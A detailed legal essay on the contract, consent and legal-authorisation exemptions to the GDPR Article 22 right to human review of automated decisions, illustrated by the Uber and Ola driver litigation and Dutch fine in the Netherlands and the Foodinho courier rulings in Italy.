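# Consent and contract exemptions to the right to human review of automated decisions

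## What Article 22 promises and what its exemptions leave

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts the use of software to make decisions about people without human involvement. It covers only decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. A company or public body is exempt when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. These exemptions are wide, and whether they remove most of the right's content depends first on what a person loses when one of them applies.

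Take a woman who applies for a loan on a bank's website and reads the next morning that the bank has refused her. The bank is the "controller", the GDPR's term for the body that decides why and how to process personal data and so answers for the decision. Her position depends on a short series of questions:

1. Did software alone make the decision, and does it affect her seriously? If a bank employee really weighed her application before the refusal went out, the case falls outside Article 22. She keeps her other rights under the GDPR (to see her data, say, or to correct them) but Article 22 gives her no claim to a second look.
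2. If software did decide alone, does the bank have an exemption? If it has none, the decision was forbidden from the start, whether or not she ever complains.
3. Does the bank rely on the contract or on her explicit consent? Then the automated refusal can be lawful, but she may ask for a human to intervene, put her side and contest the result.
4. Does the bank rely on a law that authorises the automated decision? Then she gets whatever safeguards that law contains.

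### The text and where it came from

The first paragraph of Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The second paragraph exempts decisions that are (a) necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, (b) authorised by EU or national law that lays down suitable safeguards, or (c) based on the person's explicit consent.

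Under the third paragraph, a controller that relies on exemption (a) or (c) must protect the person's interests, and must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not cover exemption (b), because there the authorising law has to supply the protection itself. Under the fourth paragraph, a controller that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political convictions, needs one of the three exemptions and also either explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

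The right against solely automated decisions predates the GDPR. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive already required member states to grant it, at least where the software evaluated personal traits such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. France insisted on the provision, which followed earlier French law (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022, *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*). France had passed its data protection act in 1978.

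### The scope test

The fullest official reading of Article 22 is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which lawyers usually call WP251, from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's former advisory body on data protection. The Working Party revised the guidelines in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them at its first plenary meeting, according to the EDPB's *Automated decision-making and profiling* page.

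The first question in any case is whether software alone took a decision with a significant effect. The word "decision" excludes very little. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the Dutch state secretary for taxation, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) counted as a decision any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. It reasoned that, under a narrower meaning, a computer could cause someone serious trouble without having "decided" anything, and that person would have no protection.

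"Solely" excludes much more. The Article 29 Working Party contrasted two online loan applications. In one, a human decides whether to lend on the strength of a profile that software has compiled, and Article 22 does not apply. In the other, an algorithm decides and the system sends out the answer with no prior and meaningful human assessment, and Article 22 does apply. A controller cannot get out of it by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The human has to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. So a bank that seats a clerk at the end of the line to click "confirm" is in the same legal position as a bank with no clerk. Both need an exemption. (The clerk's work is nominal review: a human is present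 but in practice confirms what the software produced.)

The decision must also have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person. Legal effects are easier to identify, and include cancelling a contract, refusing a housing benefit or denying citizenship. For similarly significant effects, the Working Party asked whether a decision could substantially affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact or, at its most extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Most targeted advertising doesn't have a similarly significant effect, but repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone already in financial difficulty might.

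The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried to define how serious an effect must be to count as significant. The extra time and bother of a light, routine check normally does not qualify, but consequences that last, recur or carry over into another context may well. The authority looked at the effects a type of decision could have, so a controller cannot defend its system by showing that one particular applicant was not harmed.

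### Necessity, consent and legal authorisation

A controller whose decision meets the scope test must justify it under one of the three exemptions. A "legitimate interest", which supports much ordinary data processing under the GDPR, is not one of them, as the Article 29 Working Party pointed out in a footnote.

The contract exemption applies only when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, and the Working Party wanted that word read narrowly. Automation may make decisions more consistent, reduce defaults and save time, but these benefits alone do not make profiling or automated decisions necessary. An online retailer needs a customer's card details and address to deliver the goods, but it does not need a profile of her tastes, whatever its terms and conditions contain. For decisions under Article 22, the controller must show that no other effective and less intrusive means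 would achieve the same goal.

The Working Party also considered a popular employer that advertises a job and receives tens of thousands of applications. It reasoned that the employer may find it practically impossible to identify suitable candidates without first using software to sift out irrelevant applications. Automated decisions "may be necessary" to draw up the shortlist, with a view to a contract with someone on it.

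This example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. Efficiency does not make automation necessary, but a large volume of applications apparently can, and whether a volume is unmanageable depends largely on how many people the employer will pay to read them. The Working Party set no threshold and did not discuss whether hiring more readers would count as a less intrusive means. It hedged the example and confined it to the shortlist, so no employer can cite it to justify automating the final choice. But applicants whom the software leaves off the shortlist are rejected at that stage and never reach the final choice.

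An employer with too many applications to read in advance can still provide the human review required by Article 22(3) if few rejected applicants ask for it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 30,000 people apply and that reading an application properly takes five minutes. Reading all of them takes 2,500 hours. If software rejects 29,000 and one in fifty of those applicants asks for a human review, the employer needs about 48 hours of reading. If every rejected applicant asked, the employer would face nearly the same workload that was supposed to make automation necessary.

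The consent exemption requires "explicit consent", which the GDPR does not define, and the Working Party's guidelines refer readers to a separate document on consent in general. Consent must be explicit because decisions of this kind carry significant risks, so a high level of individual control is appropriate. A controller has to show that people understood exactly what they were agreeing to, and the Working Party warned that consent is not always an appropriate basis. It recommended that controllers should not, as a rule, rely on any of the three exemptions for decisions about children, though it did not read the GDPR as an absolute ban.

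With legal authorisation, by contrast, protection depends on the quality of the authorising law. Recital 71 gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as examples. The Netherlands used this exemption broadly. Article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR lifts the ban for decisions by public bodies, unless the decision rests on profiling (roughly, using software to evaluate or predict someone's personal characteristics). But the act leaves each public body to choose its own safeguards. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers this invalid because the safeguards have to be in the law. An automated decision by a Dutch public body is therefore lawful only if another statute supplies them. The general act on administrative procedure will often be enough if officials apply it well, but vulnerable groups and particularly sensitive decisions require further safeguards.

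The authority then considered income tax. Software assesses each return for risk and picks some for an official to check. The rest get an automatic tax assessment. The choice not to pick a return relies on profiling, but it has no legal or significant effect. Fixing the amount of tax does have a legal effect, but the authority treated it as a separate, later decision that does not depend on the profiling. When the process is divided this way, neither step breaks the rule, and the taxpayer lawfully receives an assessment that no official has read. The authority was stricter about people whom software picks out as a risk. Its letter of 8 August 2025 lists meaningful human intervention before any significant consequences as a requirement (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

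### Review in advance and review on request

Without an exemption, a controller using software for a serious decision must have a human examine the case before the decision takes effect (advance review). Under the contract or consent exemption, the controller may skip that step but must provide a human review afterwards to anyone who asks (review on request). A controller that relies on either exemption but has nobody available to reconsider a refusal breaches Article 22(3).

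On paper the two reviews are about equally demanding. For review on request, too, the Article 29 Working Party required a reviewer who has the authority and capability to change the decision and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. In one respect the applicant under an exemption is even better off. If software decided her case under the consent exemption, Article 22 gives her the right to be heard and to contest the outcome, which she would not have under that article if a loan officer had decided it from the start.

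She no longer gets human review by default. She has to find out that software made the decision, learn that she can ask for a human and think it worth the trouble, and in the meantime she has no loan. The GDPR helps somewhat by requiring controllers to tell people that they make such decisions, give meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences. The Working Party suggested, as good practice, including a link to an appeals process with the decision, along with agreed timescales and a named contact. With the same aim, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions on 21 April 2026 (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, 2026, *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the authority believes the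 purpose of an explanation is to let people check the data, seek human intervention and challenge the result.

People who complain that an exemption has "displaced" human review may mean either of two things. The first is legal: an exemption applies, so the controller no longer owes the person advance review. The second is practical: nobody with the power to change the outcome looks at the case, whatever the law requires. A bank that holds a valid consent owes no advance review, but it may pass a complaint to an experienced loan officer who reverses the refusal, so the applicant still gets a real review. A benefits office may have no exemption and still provide no real review, because its officials approve whatever the screen shows. An exemption is responsible for a missing review only if it applied and the review on request that should have replaced advance review did not happen or was a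 formality.

### Prohibition or right

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 set any default. The text uses the word "right", which can be read to mean that the article has no effect until somebody invokes it.

Thouvenin and colleagues explained why the reading of Article 22(1) matters in practice. If it is a prohibition, a controller without an exemption breaks the law by running the system, and a regulator can fine it even if the decisions harmed nobody. If it is a right that people must invoke, the controller may automate decisions, but it must be able to decide another way when someone objects and no exemption applies. Thouvenin and colleagues favoured reading it as a right to invoke, based on the provision's purpose and its fit with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was then still a proposal. They conceded that most scholars read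 it as a prohibition. One Austrian and two Dutch courts had also read it that way, without explaining why.

The Article 29 Working Party had explained why, at some length. The heading of the chapter ("rights of the data subject") proves little, because the same chapter contains duties to inform people that controllers must fulfil unprompted. The consent exemption would make no sense, since nobody can object to and consent to the same processing. And if Article 22(1) were only a right to object, then an objection would already bring in a human, which is what people get under the contract and consent exemptions anyway. The rule and these two exemptions would come to the same thing. (A defender of the other reading could reply that a fresh human decision is more than human intervention in a finished one. That is true, but it is not much of a difference to hang two exemptions on.)

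The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in December 2023, in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the judgment to mean that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle and that the controller has to establish an exemption. Mike approves, because a right that people must invoke would put the burden on those least able to carry it. That seems correct, but the same objection applies to review on request, since once a contract or consent exemption applies, the applicant again has to find out about review and ask for it.

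### What makes a review meaningful

Human review, early or late, achieves little if the reviewer cannot change the result or has no good reason to try. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, provides the most detailed official treatment. It put a draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) out for consultation in March 2025 and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Both texts mainly cover advance review, which takes a decision outside Article 22. The draft adds that the same components are relevant to review on request, although it was not written for that purpose.

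The reviewer needs information, ideally more than the software had. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and a human will often recognise the typo. A warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for clocking in late may have been at the dentist. The authority warned in its March 2025 draft that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to consider such facts. Reviewers also need the skill to make the decision themselves and at least a general understanding of how the software reaches its results. If no one person has both, the authority proposes a team.

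The authority set no minimum time for a review, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it treated daily quotas as a warning sign. Reviewers also need both the formal power to change a decision and the practical ability to do so. In one of the draft's examples, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown the manager how to correct an entry.

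Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and staff had formal authority to override it. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, they often could not do so effectively because of heavy workloads, limited training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.) The Dutch draft cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, which found that staff rarely corrected the algorithm's profiles. A trainer who had helped to design the tool had warned them against it, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

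The timing of human review also matters. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considered human intervention less meaningful when it consists only of checking the software's output, since by then the decision has in essence been made. It also warned of anchoring, the tendency to hold on to whatever information comes first, such as a red risk score or the label "potential fraudster". Review on request is at a disadvantage because it starts from an automated refusal, though a thorough reviewer can overcome this.

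The simplest way for an outsider to tell whether any of this is happening is to measure how often reviewers overrule the software. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists override rates among the metrics in the final Dutch guidance. A low rate could mean that the software is good or that the reviewers have stopped looking. The March draft treats the rate as a starting point for investigation. For sharper tests, it suggests planting deliberately wrong outputs to see whether reviewers catch them, or having reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's answer. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) goes further for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, saying that more than one person should check each decision independently. It also says the organisation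 should have a formal way to settle disagreements, including those between a human and a system that reports high confidence, and should record how often its reviewers differ.

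## Uber and Ola drivers in the Netherlands

Since 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have tested Article 22 in the Dutch courts and before the Dutch data protection authority. The drivers who started these cases worked in Britain, Portugal and France, but Dutch judges and a Dutch regulator handled them because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Much of the argument concerned Uber's "deactivation" of accounts, after which a driver can no longer accept rides and loses all income from the platform. When Uber defended itself, it mainly argued that Article 22 did not apply, either because people had made the decisions or because the effects were too slight.

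### The judgments of 2021

In October 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, went to the Amsterdam District Court over drivers in the UK and Portugal who, it said, had been dismissed by an algorithm. In one case Uber's systems had detected irregular trips of a kind the company associates with fraud, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the union had reportedly seen over 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers said they had been falsely accused of fraud and immediately lost their accounts. An accusation could also affect a driver's work outside Uber, because private hire operators in London have to notify the city's transport authority when they dismiss a driver.

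The District Court gave its first judgment on 24 February 2021. *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG* (Zwenne, 2022), a set of lecture slides by a Leiden law professor, reproduces the key passages. The court declared that Uber's decisions on alleged fraud, alleged breaches of its terms, the ending of contracts and the deactivation of accounts were solely automated and had legal or similarly significant effects. It annulled the decisions and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers within a week.

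This ruling gave drivers more than any other in the dispute, but it is a weak precedent because it was a default judgment. Uber had not appeared, so the court heard no evidence about what Uber's staff did and no argument about exemptions.

Fifteen days later, the same court came to the opposite conclusion in a case that Uber did defend. Uber described a specialised "Risk team" that investigated potential fraud. Software flagged suspicious activity. Depending on how serious or prolonged the activity was, the driver received a warning or an employee investigated. The employee followed internal protocols that listed indicators of fraud, but could also weigh other facts that experience suggested were relevant. Permanent deactivation required a consistent pattern of fraud and the agreement of two team members. If they disagreed, a third investigated.

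If Uber worked as described, its staff were carrying out a fairly good form of advance review. The court accepted the description and held that Uber had not been shown to make solely automated decisions about these drivers.

Uber also blocked drivers temporarily after a fraud signal, until they contacted an employee. The court assumed that software alone imposed these blocks, but held that they had no long-lasting or permanent effect and so did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. This reasoning is weak, because the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, on which the court relied, allow a substantial effect on someone's circumstances to be enough even if it doesn't last. A driver who can't work can reasonably argue that the block has such an effect. The court also understood from Uber's explanation at the hearing that drivers regained access as soon as they made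 contact.

Ola, an Indian company that then also operated in London, did worse than Uber on one point. In a separate ruling on the same day, the District Court found that Ola's software made deductions from drivers' pay with no human involvement, which made this an automated decision under Article 22. Ola had to explain the main criteria behind it.

### The appeal and the "purely symbolic" reviewers

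On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases together. One concerned Uber's deactivation of drivers, another its systems for matching and pricing rides, and the third Ola's scoring of drivers and allocation of rides. Metikoš (2023) explained in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a case note on all three, that the drivers were by then asking for information about the software under Article 15 of the GDPR.

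The outcome still depended on Article 22, because the court held that drivers had a right to an explanation of Uber's algorithms only for decisions that fall within that article.

In the deactivation case Uber relied on the Risk team again. According to an April 2023 summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on labour law, Uber claimed that one or more members of the team in Krakow had manually investigated every case after a fraud signal. The drivers had received a notice that they had committed fraud, and had lost their accounts. Nobody at Uber had spoken to them or heard their side.

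The court held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had seen no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and permanent deactivation then depended on that conversation. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, described the outcome as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

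Both courts considered much the same account of two employees and a protocol. The District Court asked whether the process, as Uber described it, included meaningful human involvement, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the process had worked that way for these drivers. Zwenne, in slides on Zwenneblog (2023), asked whether the appeal ruling partly reversed the burden of proof. Dutch procedure normally requires claimants to prove their case, but a dismissed driver cannot prove what happened in Krakow. If Uber has to produce the evidence instead, a written protocol is no longer enough.

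(The ruling doesn't establish that the Krakow team did nothing. It establishes that Uber failed to show that the team did anything useful, and a company with good records of real investigations might have won.)

The companies were unlikely to defend ride allocation and pricing by pointing to human review. Uber's "batched matching" system grouped nearby drivers and passengers and worked out the best pairing within each group, according to ComplyCloud. No employee could approve each match while a passenger waited. The dispute was over whether such systems had significant effects. The same question arose in the Ola case, where drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the ruling.

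The Court of Appeal granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute (IViR), lists matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing among the systems whose logic the companies had to explain. Since the court had confined the right to an explanation to decisions within Article 22, granting the requests meant accepting that these systems made such decisions. That brings a great deal of platform work within the article, because the software allocates rides all day, whereas a driver may face deactivation only once.

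The companies had to disclose the factors the software used and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court found that they could protect their secrets and still give partial information, so refusing to disclose anything was neither proportionate nor necessary.

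Metikoš welcomed this part of the rulings but criticised the narrow reading of Article 15. On the court's reading, a driver has no right to an explanation of the algorithm if a person formally took the decision, even if the algorithm played the crucial part. He preferred the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 had granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated. Companies have fought so hard over scope because a finding that a human was meaningfully involved removes the ban on the decision, the right to review under Article 22 and, in the Dutch courts at least, the right to learn how the software works.

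### Penalty payments

On 5 October 2023 the District Court ruled that Uber had not fully complied with the Court of Appeal's order, because it had failed to give two of the deactivated drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, the required information. According to the union's own account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments and another €4,000 for every further day. At that rate, €584,000 represents 146 days of non-compliance.

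Uber had again cited trade secrets. It also said that "very specific circumstances" had led it to flag the two accounts and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to a news report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The Court of Appeal had dealt with both arguments six months earlier. The judge called Uber's failure to comply "serious", according to the ruling quoted in WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). The union said the judge also wondered whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

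The penalties went to the two drivers and were large for two people. The court awarded the money because Uber had withheld an explanation. The award did not compensate the drivers for lost earnings or require anyone at Uber to look at their cases again.

### The fine of August 2026

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 171 French drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The drivers objected to the information Uber gave them, its transfers of their data outside the EU and its automated deactivations. Under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads the investigation, so the file went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The CNIL worked with the Dutch authority on the evidence and the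 draft decision, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

The Dutch authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling, who saw the text of the decision, reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the authority had made it on 17 August. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

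The conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and took three forms. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, such as apparently making unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The systems also temporarily deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The authority found that software sometimes made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL reported that all three forms involved a "complete absence of human intervention" and had a significant effect, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn.

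The authority found no human role in the decisions, which goes further than the 2023 appeal ruling that the human role was symbolic. It also disagreed with the District Court, which in March 2021 had considered temporary blocks too short-lived to matter. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had no income "from one moment to the next" and that a human should have looked at the decisions first. On her account, letting a blocked driver call someone afterwards would not have been enough.

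The violations that the regulators listed do not include permanent deactivation for fraud, the decision for which Uber had described its two-person procedure. So the fine neither confirms nor contradicts the Court of Appeal's findings about the Krakow team.

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists this as a breach of Article 13, the duty to inform people when a company collects their data. According to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, which drew on a report by the news service MLex, the authority considered the reasons Uber gave for deactivations inadequate, which made the deactivations hard for drivers to understand and challenge.

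The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which was about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps fines of this kind at 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion for Uber. The fine was about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum, according to the advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026). The authority's summary does not split the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform.

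### Uber's reply and the appeal

Uber called the fine disproportionate and disputed several of the findings. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. It said that few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 across Europe for low ratings in 2021. It also told the Associated Press that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that Uber now offers human reviews and a chance to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

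Records should settle the factual dispute over whether employees made the permanent deactivation decisions, and after the 2023 ruling Uber can expect judges to ask for examples. The claim that suspensions were brief raises a harder legal question, because nobody has established how long a loss of income must last to be significant. The District Court's ruling of March 2021 helps Uber on this point. However, the Dutch authority advised in 2024 that the relevant test is the effect a type of decision could have, and an automatic block could last a long time if its length depends on how quickly a driver reaches an employee.

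The figure of 126 matters mainly for the size of the fine, because a small number would be a reason to reduce the fine but would not make the decisions lawful. The figure covers only one year of the period and one ground for deactivation, and it leaves out every driver the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published its own total.

Uber has appealed. When the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026, no court had given a final decision.

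### Contract and consent

On the public record, neither company argued that automated deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers, or that the drivers had explicitly consented to it. In February 2021 Uber made no defence. In March 2021 the District Court found that no decision by Uber fell within Article 22, so no exemption was needed. Metikoš described the exemptions when he introduced Article 22, but the only exception he reported the companies pleading in 2023 was trade secrecy, which limits the right to information and doesn't affect whether a decision may be automated.

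Kaamel noted that, when announcing the 2026 fine, the authority did not state whether Uber had invoked an exemption or how it had assessed one. If Uber did invoke one, the authority must have rejected it, since it found a violation of the ban. Such gaps should become rarer because, from 1 September 2026, two weeks after the Uber decision, Dutch law has required the authority to publish its sanction decisions, subject to the exceptions in the law on open government (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026).

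The drivers in the 2023 cases were asking for information that a controller must provide whether or not the automated decision was lawful. A consent or contract exemption would not have helped Uber or Ola, so they had no reason to plead one, and the rulings' silence on the exemptions proves less than it seems to. Of the contested Uber proceedings, the authority's investigation is the only one in which a valid exemption clearly could have protected the company.

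Even there, the contract exemption would have been hard to reconcile with the rest of Uber's case. A company that relies on it has to show that no less intrusive method would work. Uber had been telling the courts since 2021 that two employees examined every permanent deactivation for fraud. That is a less intrusive method, and Uber evidently considered it practicable. Uber has also stopped the practices that the authority condemned and continues to operate. The argument is stronger for temporary blocks, because a company may need to stop a suspected fraud before anyone has time to investigate. But Uber would then have had to give each blocked driver a human review on request. The drivers in the 2023 case had no such review, so a properly applied contract exemption would have left them better off.

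A new lawsuit may test the exemption. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a class action over Uber's automated pay and ride allocation on behalf of people who have driven for Uber in seven European countries since December 2020. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, asserts that Uber cannot rely on any exemption to Article 22. The foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate from the economic consultancy Oxera, which found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, 66.7% of drivers had lost income, on average £5,337 a year. No court has tested the claimant's figures.

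Uber cannot plausibly claim that employees choose who gets each ride. It can dispute that the effects are significant, although the Court of Appeal's ruling on matching and pricing weighs against this, or it can argue that instant allocation is necessary to perform its contracts with drivers. The necessity argument is much stronger for allocation than for deactivation, because a ride-hailing service with a human dispatcher for every trip would be a different and slower business. The argument is weaker for pay. Uber may need software to calculate fares instantly, but it does not obviously need to base them on a profile of the driver.

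### Eight years

A driver whom Uber's software deactivated in 2018 had to wait eight years for a regulator to find this illegal, and a court could still overturn the finding. Nobody complained until 2020, and the Dutch authority then dealt with the drivers' grievances in separate decisions. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. It ruled last on the automated deactivations, which had stopped drivers' income.

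By then the fine could not get any of the 171 drivers a review, and so far it has given them no other remedy. Uber had already ended the practice, and someone who lost an account in 2019 has presumably long since found other work or gone without it. Drivers receive none of the €825 million, which will go to the state if the fine survives the appeal. The delay may have raised the amount, because the authority based it on turnover three years after the conduct ended. That gives other platforms a reason to have a competent person decide on deactivations now, and the fine may do a lot of good as a deterrent.

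The civil courts were faster, but what drivers won there depended heavily on whether Uber defended the case. When it didn't, they won an order for reinstatement about four months after the union went to court. A claim that Uber defended took two and a half years to win them a right to information, and the two drivers in the penalty case then had to sue again to enforce it. The French drivers will need another case to get compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters in August 2026 that it was preparing a class action.

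## Food couriers in Italy

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, told the Italian data protection authority in two separate cases that automated decisions about its couriers were necessary to perform their contracts. Uber and Ola never made this argument in public. The authority accepted Foodinho's argument both times but still found a breach of Article 22, because couriers had no proper way to get a human to reconsider these decisions.

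### How the software ranked couriers

Foodinho's couriers deliver meals and other goods, usually by bicycle or scooter, and book their working hours in an app. Inspectors visited the company in July 2019. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), the authority's order of 10 June, sets out their findings.

Foodinho estimated from past orders how many couriers it would need in each one-hour slot, and opened that many places. Couriers with a high "excellence score" saw the calendar first, so the best slots could be full before other couriers could book them. Foodinho kept some places in each slot open to couriers whatever their score, but did not say how many.

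A new courier started with a default score, and the software then recalculated it from the last 50 deliveries. Customers and merchants could give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but only a thumbs down affected the score. Couriers also lost points if they took more than 30 seconds to accept an order.

Glovo later changed the formula. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), which followed a second round of inspections, the new score covered a courier's last 28 days of work and had four components, whose weights varied by city.

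| Component of the score | Italy, 2019 | Florence, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Merchant ratings | 5% | none |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Productivity (accepting orders, checking in on time) | 35% | none |
| Missed shifts | part of productivity | 5% |

The new formula also graded couriers against each other. The software stretched the scores in each city to fill a scale from 0 to 5. In the company's example, if the worst courier in a city had a 4 and the best had a 5, the 4 became a 0. Booking opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and in Rome and Milan some slots filled up every day. A courier who did the job quite well could therefore get a low score and lose work.

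Once a courier had checked in for a slot, another algorithm assigned individual orders. It used the courier's GPS position, vehicle and phone battery level, and the distances to the pick-up point and the customer. In 2019 the system recorded each courier's position about every 15 seconds.

Software also blocked accounts automatically under preset conditions, such as when a document had expired or a courier had to deposit cash collected from customers. The courier then had to fix the problem, and staff checked the documents before lifting the block. Deactivation was usually permanent and followed suspected fraud or other breaches of the terms. In 2022 Foodinho recorded 53,861 blocks and 6,369 deactivations.

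### The reasoning of 2021

Foodinho denied that software alone made the decisions, saying that people at Glovo had chosen the parameters and that Foodinho could adjust them locally. It argued that even if software alone made the decisions, the scoring was necessary to perform its contracts with couriers. It added that couriers could already reach a human by in-app chat, by email or at a help desk.

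Garante Privacy rejected the first argument and found that Article 22 applied. Someone has to set the parameters of any algorithm, but that does not involve a human in each decision. Foodinho had told the inspectors that scoring was "generally automated". Staff could correct a score if a courier reported an unfair rating, but ratings were only one of many inputs. The effect on couriers was significant because the score determined their access to slots, and so to paid work.

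The authority then accepted, in a single clause, that the contract exemption applied because the processing was necessary to perform a contract between the parties. In the same sentence, it said that Foodinho had not put the required safeguards in place. It did not explain why the scoring was necessary or apply the test in the EU guidelines, which is whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

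The authority found no evidence that Foodinho gave couriers a way to exercise their rights under Article 22(3), or that couriers knew they had these rights. Foodinho told couriers in its privacy notice that it made no automated decisions, so couriers who believed this had no reason to ask for a review.

The chat, email address and help desk existed. More than 600 people had full access to the systems for managing orders and messages, and Foodinho said that each of them might have to assist over 30 couriers at once. The authority thought this claim greatly exaggerated, because fewer than 5,000 couriers made a delivery in any given month. Couriers evidently had plenty of people to contact, but Foodinho did not show that any of these people had the job of reconsidering a score.

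The authority also required more than individual review. It faulted Foodinho for failing to check regularly whether its algorithms produced accurate results, used relevant data and avoided discrimination. Review on request is a poor substitute for such checks, because a courier who contests her own score cannot see how the formula scores other couriers.

The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to change how it processed couriers' data and to verify that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). Foodinho then had 18,684 registered couriers. The legal commentary *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* explains that the authority set a fine of €2.6 million, evidently this one, by applying the penalty for the gravest breach, which was of the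 GDPR's general principles. The amount is therefore weak evidence of how seriously the authority took the missing human review.

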